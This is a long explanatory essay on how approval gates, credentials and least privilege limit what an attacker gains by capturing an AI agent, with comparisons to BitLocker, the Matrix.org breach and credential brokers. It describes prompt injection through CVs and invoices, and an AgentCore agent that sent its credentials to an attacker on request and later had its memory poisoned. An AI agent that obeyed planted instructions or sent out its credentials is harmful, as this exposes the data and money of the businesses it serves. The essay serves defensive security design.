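# Removing human approval from AI agents: what an attacker who captures the agent gains

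## What an attacker gains by capturing an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, send messages or move money. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and handle invoices. A model can misread its task, and outsiders can sometimes steer it, so many agents stop before certain actions and wait for someone or something other than the agent to approve. This stopping point is called an approval gate. An agent that stops every minute for a click saves its user little work, so there is steady pressure to remove approval gates.

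An AI agent is captured when an outsider gains control of what it does, by whatever route. If the agent is allowed to act without asking its user, it can also do so under the outsider's control. Debates about removing human approval tend to focus on whether the agent is reliable enough to go without it, which leaves out this possibility. How bad a capture is depends on which actions require approval, who gives it, and exactly what it covers.

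### From text to action

A language model alone produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how software around the model, usually called the host, turns that text into actions. The host shows the model a set of tool definitions, and the model answers with a structured call, such as a refund tool's name with an amount and a destination account. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, which may use it to choose the next step. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), manipulating the prompt of a model with tools can produce wrong actions instead of wrong text.

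The host can execute the call only because it holds a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. Many credentials work for anyone who presents them, so a service that receives a valid static key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one, or from a thief using the key elsewhere. Newer token systems let the issuer limit a token to certain kinds of action, but the limits are coarse. For example, permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task.

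An approval gate sits between the model's call and its execution. Surapani and colleagues list six places for such a check, from a guard beside the model to the service that carries out the action. A check near the model has access to the task, but calls that take another path bypass it. It is much harder to get around a check at the service, though that check can often identify only who holds the credential.

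Common developer tools leave this gap open by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three restrict which tools a model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. LangChain and LlamaIndex require human approval only where a developer adds it. In a test, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that redirected a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The call ran because the tool was allowed and the account number was well formed.

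### Four routes to capture

Attackers can capture an agent through prompt injection, a method specific to language models. They plant instructions in content the agent reads to redirect it from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The line can work because the model predicts the next token from a single run of text, with nothing inside the model separating the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's words. David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate this vulnerability and recommends designing systems on the assumption that it will remain.

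A hidden instruction can do much more when the model has tools. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

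Malware running under the user's account on the same machine can often start the agent and give it a prompt directly, so it doesn't need to trick the agent with words. If the account can edit the agent's settings file, the malware can also change when the agent asks for permission. A compromised add-on has a similar effect. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, gives a hypothetical example in guidance written with five partner agencies, including the American agency CISA. The guidance came out on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). In the example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

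An attacker who steals an agent's tokens can use them without going through the agent. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent for sales. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August an intruder used Drift's tokens to export large volumes of customer records from Salesforce, the sales database to which Drift connected. The tokens were valid, so the intruder did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Some of the tokens also opened Google Workspace email accounts that their owners had connected to Drift. The intruder could not reach other accounts at the same companies because the tokens did not allow it.

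The remaining route is to ask the agent directly. An agent that serves the public takes requests from strangers by design, and if it has rights that they lack, a well-chosen request may be enough. The six agencies give an example from inside a company. An agent that installs security patches has write access to every machine's files, and an employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, without anyone having broken in or hidden anything in a document.

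These routes call for different defences. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) usefully lists token theft separately from the manipulation of an agent. A manipulated agent is still the authorized party, so a check inside its own software has a chance to intervene. That check can't stop a thief who replays the token from another computer, because the thief never uses the agent's software.

### Hardy's compiler and the rule of least privilege

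Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" decades before language models. Norm Hardy, a systems architect, took the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he calls his account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the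 operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

In Hardy's account, blame is hard to assign. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when someone added the license, and nobody could have noticed without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. The obvious repairs also fail, because forbidding output to SYSX would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating forever. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, with no way to indicate which applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

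A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for BILL, which the customer didn't have. Agents can be confused in the same way, and the problem is worse for them because the attacker's request may arrive in the middle of an email, mixed with everything else the agent reads, while the compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that a programmer can repair a classical deputy but can realistically only limit the damage from a model.

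The principle of least privilege, the classic rule for limiting damage, predates Hardy's essay. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It justifies the rule first by the harm that an accident or error can do, and only then by misuse. An earlier working note, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and says that most violations seem to happen for short-term programming convenience. The home files license appears to be one such violation, since the compiler needed to write to one file in SYSX but received the right to write to all of them.

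Least privilege cannot remove a dangerous right that an agent needs for its job, such as a mail assistant's right to send mail. For such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder offer separation of privilege, under which an action requires two keys with separate holders, so deceiving one holder is not enough. Their glossary also includes an early form of the approval gate, called a "prescript". This is a rule that must be followed before access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

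### The claim stated exactly

An attacker who captures an AI agent can take any action that the agent's credentials allow and that doesn't need approval from outside the agent. Together, these actions are the agent's unattended authority.

Suppose an agent's credentials let it read, draft, send and delete mail, but sending and deleting need the owner's approval. Its unattended authority, meaning what it can do without approval, is reading and drafting. If the owner stops requiring approval for sending, the agent can send mail without asking, and so can anyone who captures it. The user and the attacker gain the same set of actions. Least privilege instead reduces what the credentials allow, which also reduces what the agent can do without approval.

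David C makes nearly the same point, warning that an attacker who uses prompt injection against an agent with tools can do whatever they could do with direct access to those tools. Subtracting G from A also accounts for the gates, but it needs some care because a settings page doesn't always show the real A or G.

The actions that human approval keeps from an attacker depend on how the attacker captures the agent. An approval prompt in the agent's own software protects against planted instructions, but malware that can edit the settings can turn it off, and a thief who steals the agent's access token can bypass it by using the token outside that software. Against a stolen token, approval blocks only the actions that the service itself holds until a person approves them.

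An agent's unattended authority, meaning the actions it can take without approval, can also grow. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with a user they call O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can open a file, one must check O'Hara's present rights and also whether O'Hara can change those rights, or change who may change them. If an agent can edit its own permissions without approval, its unattended authority effectively already includes every action those permissions control. Secrets stored in readable data have a similar effect. The Drift intruder searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys, each of which might open a system that Drift's tokens did not cover.

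Harm often comes from a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but reading the file and then emailing its contents is a leak. An owner who reviews A minus G one action at a time can easily miss such sequences.

David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that would partly break the symmetry between user and attacker. Under this rule, when a model processes content from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose the right to send until it had finished with the message, so A would shrink whenever planted instructions could arrive. The rule is attractive, but it would make a mail assistant less useful, since much of its purpose is to answer strangers. It also doesn't protect against malware or a stolen token.

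The equality concerns only what someone in control of the agent can do, not how likely anyone is to gain control. Mellafe Zuvic reports a benchmark of 27 models under prompt injection. Twelve cheap models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Yet A minus G is identical for these two models when they run in the same agent with the same credentials and gates. The percentages count attempts in trials where the attack had already reached the model, so they are not yearly chances of capture. Later experiments on hijacked models measure compromise and harm separately.

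### A mail assistant, in numbers

The following example is invented, figures included. A mail assistant reads its owner's mailbox and drafts replies, and the owner approves each message before it goes out. The chance that someone captures the assistant in a given year is 2%. The owner is thinking of letting it send without approval. An attacker in control could then write to customers in the owner's name, perhaps with new bank details for their next payment, and this would raise the loss from a capture by 49,000 euros. The expected yearly loss therefore rises by

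0.02 × 49,000 = 980 euros.

This calculation keeps the 2% fixed, but an assistant that can send mail unattended is probably a more attractive target, which would raise that figure. If a single loss of 49,000 euros would ruin the owner, they also have reason to pay more than 980 euros a year to avoid it.

A perfect gate would save 980 euros a year, but the owner who does the approving will miss some bad actions. If the gate catches a share r of them, and we assume for simplicity that all bad actions cost about the same, it saves 980 × r euros a year. If the assistant sends 1,000 messages a year and each takes ten seconds to approve, the owner spends about 2.8 hours a year approving them. The gate is worth using if an hour of the owner's time is worth less than roughly 350 × r euros. At 40 euros an hour, the gate would have to catch more than about 11% of bad actions.

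Developers of coding agents have some measurements that bear on whether people reach that rate. The sum also treats r as independent of the number of requests, which it very likely isn't. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically, so the owner may approve the thousandth email of the year without reading it. The owner could require approval only for messages to new addresses, which would take far less time and might mean each request is read properly. But an attacker who sends new bank details to existing customers would not trigger that check.

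## BitLocker without a PIN: a disk key released with no person present

Long before anyone built AI agents, designers of disk encryption had to decide how much a machine may do without a person. A computer with an encrypted disk needs the key every time it starts, whether or not someone is there to supply it. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, normally gets the key without a person's help. This is called unattended key release, meaning that a device or service releases or uses a key with no person present. The case involves no language model, so the only question is what a person would have added.

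### How the disk unlocks itself

BitLocker encrypts a disk's data with one key and encrypts that key with a second, the volume master key. Anyone who has the disk and the master key can read everything. The disk holds the master key only in encrypted form, usually with more than one way to decrypt it. *Windows BitLocker*, an account of an earlier flaw by the security firm Neodyme, shows two ways on a newly installed Windows 11 machine. One is a long recovery number, which Windows had saved to the user's Microsoft account. The other is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside the computer.

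With the TPM, an ordinary start goes as follows:

1. Someone presses the power button. The firmware, which is the software built into the computer's hardware, checks Microsoft's digital signature on the Windows boot manager. The boot manager is a small program on an unencrypted part of the disk, and this check is called Secure Boot.
2. The TPM's registers record measurements of the start-up process, including the state of Secure Boot.
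3. The boot manager reads the encrypted master key from the disk and asks the TPM to decrypt it.
4. The TPM compares its registers with the values Windows chose when it locked the key. If they match, it releases the master key.
5. The boot manager uses the master key to unlock the data key, and Windows starts.
6. Windows asks the user to sign in.

One of the registers prevents software that runs later from obtaining the key. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* explains that Windows locks the key to a value of 0 in this register, and the boot manager changes the value to 1 before it passes control to any other program. If a rogue operating system then requests the key, the TPM refuses because the values no longer match. If someone has altered the firmware settings or critical start-up files, BitLocker prompts for the recovery number.

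Without a PIN, BitLocker unlocks the disk before the sign-in screen appears. A thief who switches on a stolen laptop therefore has a running computer with the disk key in its memory, and only the software protects the files. Any flaw that lets the thief bypass the sign-in screen exposes them.

Microsoft calls this mode TPM-only. Windows 11 uses it by default, according to Compass Security, and Neodyme says its staff see it more often than any other setup in companies.

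### What a start-up PIN adds, and what it costs

In the mode called TPM with PIN, the TPM keeps the key until someone types a PIN before Windows starts, so a thief who has the whole laptop can't get past the prompt. The PIN also prevents some attacks on the hardware. In many laptops, the TPM is a separate chip that sends the master key to the processor over unprotected wires. *A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities* (Afonin, 2026) describes a demonstration that read the key off those wires in 43 seconds, using a circuit board that costs less than ten dollars. This attack doesn't work before someone enters the PIN, because the TPM hasn't sent the key yet.

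A short PIN would be easy to guess if the TPM did not limit attempts. Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reports flaws that cut the time needed to try every six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days, or from about ten minutes per guess to less than two seconds. The affected AMD machines probably need new firmware, and those with the affected Winbond memory chips need new hardware. Microsoft recommends a longer PIN with letters as well as digits against skilled attackers. Even at the faster rate, trying every eight-character code of lowercase letters and digits would take more than 150,000 years. Afonin describes a worse attack on some older AMD processors, which extracts the chip's secret and lets the attacker guess the PIN on other hardware with no limit.

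Despite these benefits, Microsoft leaves the PIN off by default. A PIN requires a person at every start, so a server that restarts after an update at three in the morning would wait at the prompt until someone arrived, as would a ticket kiosk after a power cut. Eclypsium (2026), a firmware security company, warns that PINs disrupt the overnight restarts many IT departments rely on for updates. A user who forgets the PIN also can't reach any files until a support team supplies the recovery number. A home user with no support team may well go without encryption if the TPM-only option isn't available.

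Microsoft considers TPM-only mode enough against an opportunist with little skill or limited physical access, and recommends adding a PIN against an attacker with skill and plenty of time. This makes sense as long as getting past TPM-only mode takes skill or equipment.

Entering the PIN approves only the computer's startup. After that, every program on the computer can use the unlocked disk. A laptop waking from sleep doesn't require the PIN again, because the key stayed in memory. Microsoft therefore advises people who need strong protection to turn sleep off, and to shut down or hibernate the laptop before it leaves their control.

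### YellowKey

In May 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare-Eclipse published YellowKey, an attack on TPM-only machines that needed very little skill. It exploited a flaw in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small repair system that a computer can start in place of Windows. The repair system is Microsoft's own software, so it can start with the disk already unlocked, but it normally shows only a restricted set of tools. iTnews' *USB stick opens Windows BitLocker drives in new zero-day* describes how an attacker with specially prepared files on a USB stick could make it open a command prompt instead, which gave free access to the disk without a password. The TPM had already supplied the key, so the attack did not have to break the encryption.

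Eclypsium reports that two other researchers, Kevin Beaumont and Will Dormann, confirmed that the published code worked. Microsoft's entry for YellowKey in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVE-2026-45585), as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists Windows 11 versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1 and Windows Server 2025 as affected. Eclypsium and iTnews also list Windows Server 2022. According to Eclypsium, Windows 10 is not affected.

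An attacker needs physical access to the computer, which helped keep the official severity score at 6.8 out of 10. That requirement offers little reassurance for disk encryption, because people encrypt laptops in case someone else gets hold of them.

Microsoft had no patch ready when the code came out. On 19 May it published an advisory, *Windows BitLocker Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), with temporary measures for customers worried about theft, such as companies whose employees travel with laptops. Two days later it replaced the manual instructions with a script that stops one program from running when the recovery environment starts. The advisory recorded no attacks so far but rated them "more likely". Okemwa's *Windows 11’s June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (2026) reports that the permanent fix came with the June security update. On 17 June NCSC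 Ireland's *Security Feature bypass in Windows* (2026) urged organizations to test the update and install it with the highest priority.

Okemwa's title calls the flaw a "backdoor" because its discoverer, Nightmare-Eclipse, suspects it was deliberate. Nightmare-Eclipse pointed out that the component responsible also exists in ordinary Windows, but without the behaviour that causes the flaw. That is weak evidence of intent, and Afonin notes that Rairii, a researcher who has found several BitLocker flaws, objects to the term "backdoor".

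The published code failed on machines with a start-up PIN. YellowKey works only after the TPM has unlocked the disk, because it cannot extract a key from the TPM itself. With a PIN set, the TPM does not unlock the disk until someone types the PIN. Microsoft says in its advisory that these machines are not exploitable, and Dormann also recommended a PIN.

Nightmare-Eclipse disagreed, claiming to have a variant that also gets past the PIN, but declined to publish it, saying "what's out there is already bad enough". iTnews does not report how the variant works or whether the owner would first have to type the PIN. If the owner must type it, the variant would be no use to a thief who finds a switched-off laptop on a train, although it might work for someone who tampers with the machine and waits for the owner to enter the PIN.

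The researcher's record gives the claim some support. Attackers have used at least three of the same person's other Windows exploits, according to SecurityWeek, and YellowKey worked as described. But CSO Online's *GreatXML zero-day BitLocker bypass doesn’t seem to work, yet* (2026) reports that a second BitLocker attack, which the researcher released in June, failed when an independent expert tried it as first described. Microsoft's catalogue entry, last updated on 10 August, still lists machines with a PIN as safe from YellowKey. Eclypsium goes further than the evidence in treating the variant as real. Its advice to assume that a PIN makes an attack harder but not impossible is still sound, given the attacks on some AMD chips.

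### What the chip cannot check

The June update repaired the recovery environment, but the TPM still releases the key to anyone who presses the power button. It can check which software is starting but not who started it, so it can't distinguish a thief from the owner.

Even the check on the software is coarse, because the TPM by default accepts any boot manager with a valid Microsoft signature. Neodyme's account describes a flaw called bitpixie, in which the boot manager failed to erase the master key from memory in one unusual situation. Microsoft fixed this in late 2022, but an attacker could still load an old copy that had the flaw. Microsoft has been working to make computers reject the old signatures, but Afonin wrote in May 2026 that it had not yet enforced this everywhere.

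Another exploit from Nightmare-Eclipse, FastUnlock, appeared in November. It lets someone at a locked Windows computer run programs without signing in, according to Ferreira (2026), *New Windows 11 lock screen zero-day unlocks BitLocker-protected PCs*. KBY Technologies' *Windows FastUnlock Lock-Screen Bypass* reported on 22 November that Microsoft had issued no fix and that there were no known attacks. TPM-only encryption doesn't help, because the computer unlocks its disk before showing the lock screen. A PIN helps if the thief finds the laptop switched off, but not if it is asleep, because the owner has already typed the PIN.

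TPM-only encryption still protects a disk that someone removes and connects to another computer, and it defeats many attempts to start the machine with altered software. But it can't distinguish an authorized start from an unauthorized one, which usually takes a person at the keyboard.

### Unlocking only on the home network

Server operators who can't have a person present at every start sometimes rely on the machine's network location instead. In network-bound disk encryption, a program called Clevis runs on the computer with the encrypted disk, and a program called Tang runs on another server on the network. When the computer starts, Clevis exchanges messages with Tang and uses the result to reconstruct the disk key. Tang never stores or receives the key. If Clevis can't reach a Tang server, the computer keeps trying and does not start.

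Tang protects the disk from a thief who carries the whole server out of the building, which a TPM alone does not. According to OKD's *Disk encryption technology comparison*, part of the documentation for a platform that runs server software, a stolen machine with only a TPM decrypts its own disks when the thief turns it on. With Tang, the thief would also need access to the server's home network. Oracle's *About Network-Bound Disk Encryption* adds that the usual passphrase still unlocks the disk outside that network, so the operator has to protect the passphrase too.

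Tang does not stop an intruder who starts the encrypted server in its usual location, because Tang responds to any machine that can reach it, without authenticating it. OKD's documentation warns that any such machine can decrypt other disks that rely on the same Tang server, so a dishonest employee could move a disk to another computer in the same building and decrypt it there. Operators can prevent this by requiring both the TPM and Tang. They can also log requests to Tang and look for any that arrive outside planned maintenance, although a log entry may come too late to protect the data.

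The table shows when each design unlocks the disk for someone who has no PIN, passphrase or recovery number. It leaves out attacks on the chips and flaws such as bitpixie.

| What the intruder does | TPM only | TPM with PIN | Tang only | TPM and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the disk in another computer, off the network | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Reads the disk in another computer, on the network | Locked | Locked | Unlocks | Locked |
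| Steals the whole machine and starts it elsewhere | Unlocks | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Starts the machine where it stands | Unlocks | Locked | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| Takes over the machine while it is running | Already unlocked | Already unlocked | Already unlocked | Already unlocked |

Microsoft offers a compromise called Network Unlock. A computer that normally needs a PIN can start without one when it is connected by cable to a particular server on the company's network. A laptop needs its PIN in a hotel room but can update itself overnight at the office. The company accepts the risk of an intruder in the building so that computers there can restart unattended.

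### Conditions a captured agent also meets

Companies can put similar conditions on an AI agent. Suppose a payment service accepts an agent's request only if it comes from the approved program, on the company's network, with a valid credential. These checks would block a thief who copied the credential and used it from home. But if planted instructions in an invoice redirect the agent, the request still comes from the approved program on the right network, and the payment goes through. The same applies to a key that an agent or a separate service uses remotely, and in that case the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine.

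A condition that an attacker can also satisfy is not approval, though it may help limit where an attack can come from. The start-up PIN counts as approval because the thief doesn't know it. A PIN stored in a file that the agent can read would not count, because an attacker who captured the agent could read it too.

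## Credentials an agent can use but not see: Matrix.org, Amazon AgentCore and credential brokers

The thief in the BitLocker case needed physical access to the laptop. Many other keys are held by a program that uses them for anyone who sends it a valid request. An intruder who can reach such a program over a network can use the key without copying it or going near the machine. This is how an intruder took over much of the network behind Matrix.org, a public chat service, in 2019. Companies now place similar programs between AI agents and their credentials, so that an attacker who captures an agent can't get the keys from it.

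### How an SSH agent signs on request

Administrators usually log in to remote servers with SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections. The server keeps a list of the public keys it accepts, and an administrator proves possession of the matching private key by signing a message specific to that connection. To avoid typing the private key's passphrase at every login, many administrators run an SSH agent, a small program that holds the unlocked key in memory and signs with it on request. SSH agents are much older than AI agents and contain no language model.

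Forwarding lets another machine use the SSH agent. Suppose an administrator has logged in from a laptop to server A and wants to continue to server B. With forwarding on, server A has a channel back to the laptop. When B requests a signature, A passes the request through this channel to the SSH agent on the laptop. The SSH agent signs with the private key, which never leaves the laptop, and B accepts the login.

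Anyone with full control of A can send requests through the same channel as long as the administrator stays connected. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding*, a blog post prompted by the Matrix.org breach, quotes the SSH manual's warning that such an attacker "cannot obtain key material from the agent" but can use the keys to log in as their owner.

### The Matrix.org breach

Matrix is an open protocol for chat. In 2019 its developers ran the largest public server, Matrix.org, and its supporting services on about 30 machines. On 13 March an intruder exploited a known flaw in an outdated copy of Jenkins, the software that built and tested the project's code. The intruder then reached a second build machine, an old Mac Pro, and set up an attack that would trigger when someone logged in with SSH agent forwarding on.

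Three weeks later, at 12:32 GMT on 4 April, a team member logged in to the Mac for maintenance, with SSH agent forwarding on to make it easier to reach other machines. The trap used the forwarded agent to log in to as many other servers as it could, and added the intruder's public key to the list of keys accepted for the superuser account on each. On 5 April the intruder captured two more machines through another developer's SSH agent.

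An outside researcher warned the team on 9 April that Jenkins was out of date. While checking for damage the next day, the team found an unfamiliar login key on the build server, and then found it on 19 machines in all. On 11 April they locked the intruder out, took Matrix.org offline and began rebuilding the network from scratch. They logged out every user, and people without a backup of their encryption keys lost access to old encrypted messages.

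The team also had to replace every secret the intruder might have copied, and they missed one. A confusing settings page at Cloudflare, the company that directed visitors to the site, led them to replace a personal key instead of the administrators' key. On 12 April the intruder used the administrators' key, which still worked, to send visitors to a page mocking the project.

The intruder had copied the Cloudflare key and could still use it after the lockout. The engineers' login keys never left their laptops, and the intruder could use them only while the engineers were connected. But the intruder needed only one login to each server to install their own key, and changing the engineers' keys would not have removed it.

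### Approving each signature, or not forwarding at all

Common advice at the time was to forward an SSH agent only to trusted machines. Several engineers had turned on forwarding for every Matrix.org server, reasoning that they could trust their own machines. After the breach, the team disabled forwarding on all the servers.

An administrator can still reach server B through server A with SSH's ProxyJump setting. Server A then only relays encrypted traffic, and the login to B happens on the administrator's laptop, so A has no channel to the SSH agent. If someone on A tampers with the connection, SSH warns the user. The Matrix.org team recommended that a server that regularly needs to fetch private code have a separate key, stored on that server, that permits little else.

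People who keep using SSH agent forwarding can require approval each time the key is used. The standard SSH agent can ask its owner to confirm every use, and some hardware keys sign only when someone touches them. Either measure would probably have exposed the trap, because an engineer expecting one request would have seen many.

Asking the owner to confirm each use of a key gives less protection against an intruder who waits for a genuine request. The Matrix.org team pointed out that a hijacker could send a request at about the same time as the genuine one, so that the owner confirms the wrong one. Requiring a touch on a hardware key has the same problem, because the touch proves that a person is present but doesn't show which server is about to accept the login.

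The team also decided to manage all lists of accepted keys centrally and to stop accounts from editing their own, because such an edit had turned a brief login into permanent access. They gave each person several keys with narrower rights, and concluded that nobody should log in over SSH as the superuser.

### One chat message and every agent in the region

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service on which companies run AI agents. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, which separates it from other agents, and needs AWS credentials to do things like call a model or read its stored memory. If a permanent key were in the agent's code, anyone who obtained the code would have the key, so AgentCore provides temporary credentials through a metadata service. Software inside the virtual machine requests them from a fixed internal address, and they carry the permissions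 of the agent's "execution role".

The metadata service cannot determine why software is requesting a role's credentials. AWS warns in its security guidance that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain them from the service, and advises customers to choose the role's permissions carefully.

An AI agent with a tool for making web requests is one such actor. On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity announced a chain of flaws, named AgentCorruption, that let one prompt take over every AgentCore agent in the same account and AWS region (a geographical group of data centres). In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) describes how the researchers built a simple agent and asked it in the chat to fetch its credentials and send them to a server they controlled. The agent did so. The attack worked equally well when the agent had a tool for running commands instead. The researchers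 did not need to hide the request in a document, so an attacker targeting a real company would only have to chat with a publicly accessible agent.

This is worse than the SSH case in one respect, because the metadata service gives out the credentials themselves. The researchers could use them from their own computer until the credentials expired some hours later.

The credentials' reach depended on the role, and the one that AgentCore attached by default covered every AgentCore resource in the region. According to Cornelißen, the researchers used it to list the other agents, download their source code, and call internal agents that were never meant to be public. They could also read users' private conversations and retrieve the keys that agents used for outside services. These shared permissions let an attacker bypass the isolation that virtual machines provided between agents.

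To keep their access after the credentials expired, the researchers then wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory. Before every answer, each agent was to fetch a page from an attacker's server and follow the instructions on it. The intruder at Matrix.org used a login key for the same purpose. A company that only waited for the stolen credentials to expire would still have had captured agents talking to employees who had no reason to distrust them.

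### Amazon's response

Zenity reported the metadata problem to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS moved AgentCore to a second version of the metadata service. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that software must now make one kind of request to get a session token before it can request anything else. This stops a tool that can only fetch a given page, but an agent that can run commands can make both requests.

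AWS took longer to change the default role, which Zenity found unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September AWS had removed the role's rights to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets. Cornelißen says that AWS closed the first report as "informative" and does not regard the findings as a vulnerability. A spokesperson called them "expected and documented behavior".

This is a reasonable defence of the metadata service, because software that needs credentials must get them from somewhere and AWS had documented the risk. It is a poor defence of the default role, since an agent that answers customers doesn't need to read another agent's conversations. AWS told customers that the policies its command-line tool created were too broad for production, but such a warning only helps if developers go back and tighten permissions that already work. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks'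 security research team, describes a starter kit that creates the agent's role along with its storage and memory, so a developer might never look at the role.

The example role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* is now much narrower, with no access to other agents' memories or stored secrets. The role can still download program images from every repository in the account's region, which may include other agents' code and any passwords developers left there. It also lets the agent obtain an access token for a user by supplying the user's name, without proof that the user has signed in. AWS advises companies to deny that permission in production if their application can supply such proof.

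AWS explains on its security blog that the execution role applies to everything the agent does, and that the runtime's settings can't reduce it for a single run. The agent's code can, however, request a second set of temporary credentials with fewer rights for each task. This limits the damage from an ordinary mistake but does much less against capture, because an attacker who can reach the metadata service can still request credentials for the full role. To limit what that attacker gains, the execution role itself has to be narrow.

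KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported on 2 December that Amazon had previewed separate identities for individual agents at its conference in Las Vegas. A separate identity makes it easier to give an agent only the rights it needs, although someone still has to decide what those are.

### One request through a credential broker

The AgentCore attack began with an agent that could obtain its own credentials and send them away. A credential broker is a separate service that holds a secret and attaches it to an agent's requests, so that the agent never sees it. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* describes an open-source broker of this kind. If an agent wants to open an issue on GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code, the request goes as follows:

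1. The agent writes an ordinary web request, with a meaningless placeholder where GitHub expects a token.
2. The request goes to the broker, which preferably runs on a different machine. The agent's computer trusts the broker's certificates, so the broker can decrypt the request.
3. The broker looks for GitHub in its list of allowed services. It attaches no credential to a request for any service that is missing from the list.
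4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it on.
5. GitHub accepts the token and opens the issue.
6. The broker records the time, the agent, the service and the credential it used.

If planted instructions tell the agent to reveal its GitHub token, it can reveal only the placeholder. The agent can propose adding a service or credential, but a person must approve the proposal and supply the new token.

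Infisical demonstrates the swap with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a test website that repeats whatever it receives. The website returns the placeholder without the broker and the real credential with it. That reply goes back to the agent, so the demonstration also shows a gap in the design. Infisical's assurance that the agent never gets the real value holds only if no allowed service repeats it. GitHub is unlikely to send a token back in normal use, but a debugging page or a carelessly written error message might, so an owner should be wary of adding services with either to the list.

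An attacker who captures the agent can still do anything at GitHub that the token permits. If the token allows deleting code, for example, the broker will attach it to the attacker's deletion request. The person who approved the connection approved GitHub as a destination and the use of a particular token, without seeing any of the requests that would follow.

The broker helps more once the owner discovers the capture. Revoking the agent's access to the broker cuts it off from every connected service at once, and the owner has no tokens to replace unless a service has leaked one. Matrix.org's forgotten Cloudflare key shows how much this could help. The benefit depends on isolating the broker from the attacker, and Infisical acknowledges that running it on the agent's own machine provides no isolation.

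### Permission for one request

HashiCorp takes a different approach in Vault, its system for storing secrets, and tries to reduce what the agent may ask for. It announced features for AI agents as an early-access programme. When an agent acts for a person, Vault allows an action only if four sets of permissions all include it:

allowed = H ∩ B ∩ C ∩ T

H is what the person may do, and B is what the agent's own policies permit. C is a ceiling on what the agent may ever do on a person's behalf. T is the set of permissions in the token for the current request. In HashiCorp's example, T allows the agent to read one secret at one location.

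Suppose an employee can read 200 secrets, the agent's policies cover 20 of those, and the ceiling rules out 5 of the 20. An attacker who captured the agent could read the remaining 15 if no token restricted access further. If the agent needs a token and has one for a single secret, the attacker can read only that secret, and only until the token expires.

Vault's calculation is sound, but the result depends on who decides what goes into T. If a person or a fixed procedure sets T before the agent reads any outside text, instructions planted in that text can't widen it. If the agent can request whatever it seems to need, an attacker can make it request each of the 15 secrets in turn. HashiCorp has an authorization server, which issues the tokens, set T, so a company that uses Vault has to make sure the server doesn't simply grant what the agent requests.

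Also, unlike Infisical's broker, Vault gives the agent the password itself. An attacker who captures the agent can copy the password and use it elsewhere until it expires or someone changes it, even if the token used to read it lasted only a minute.

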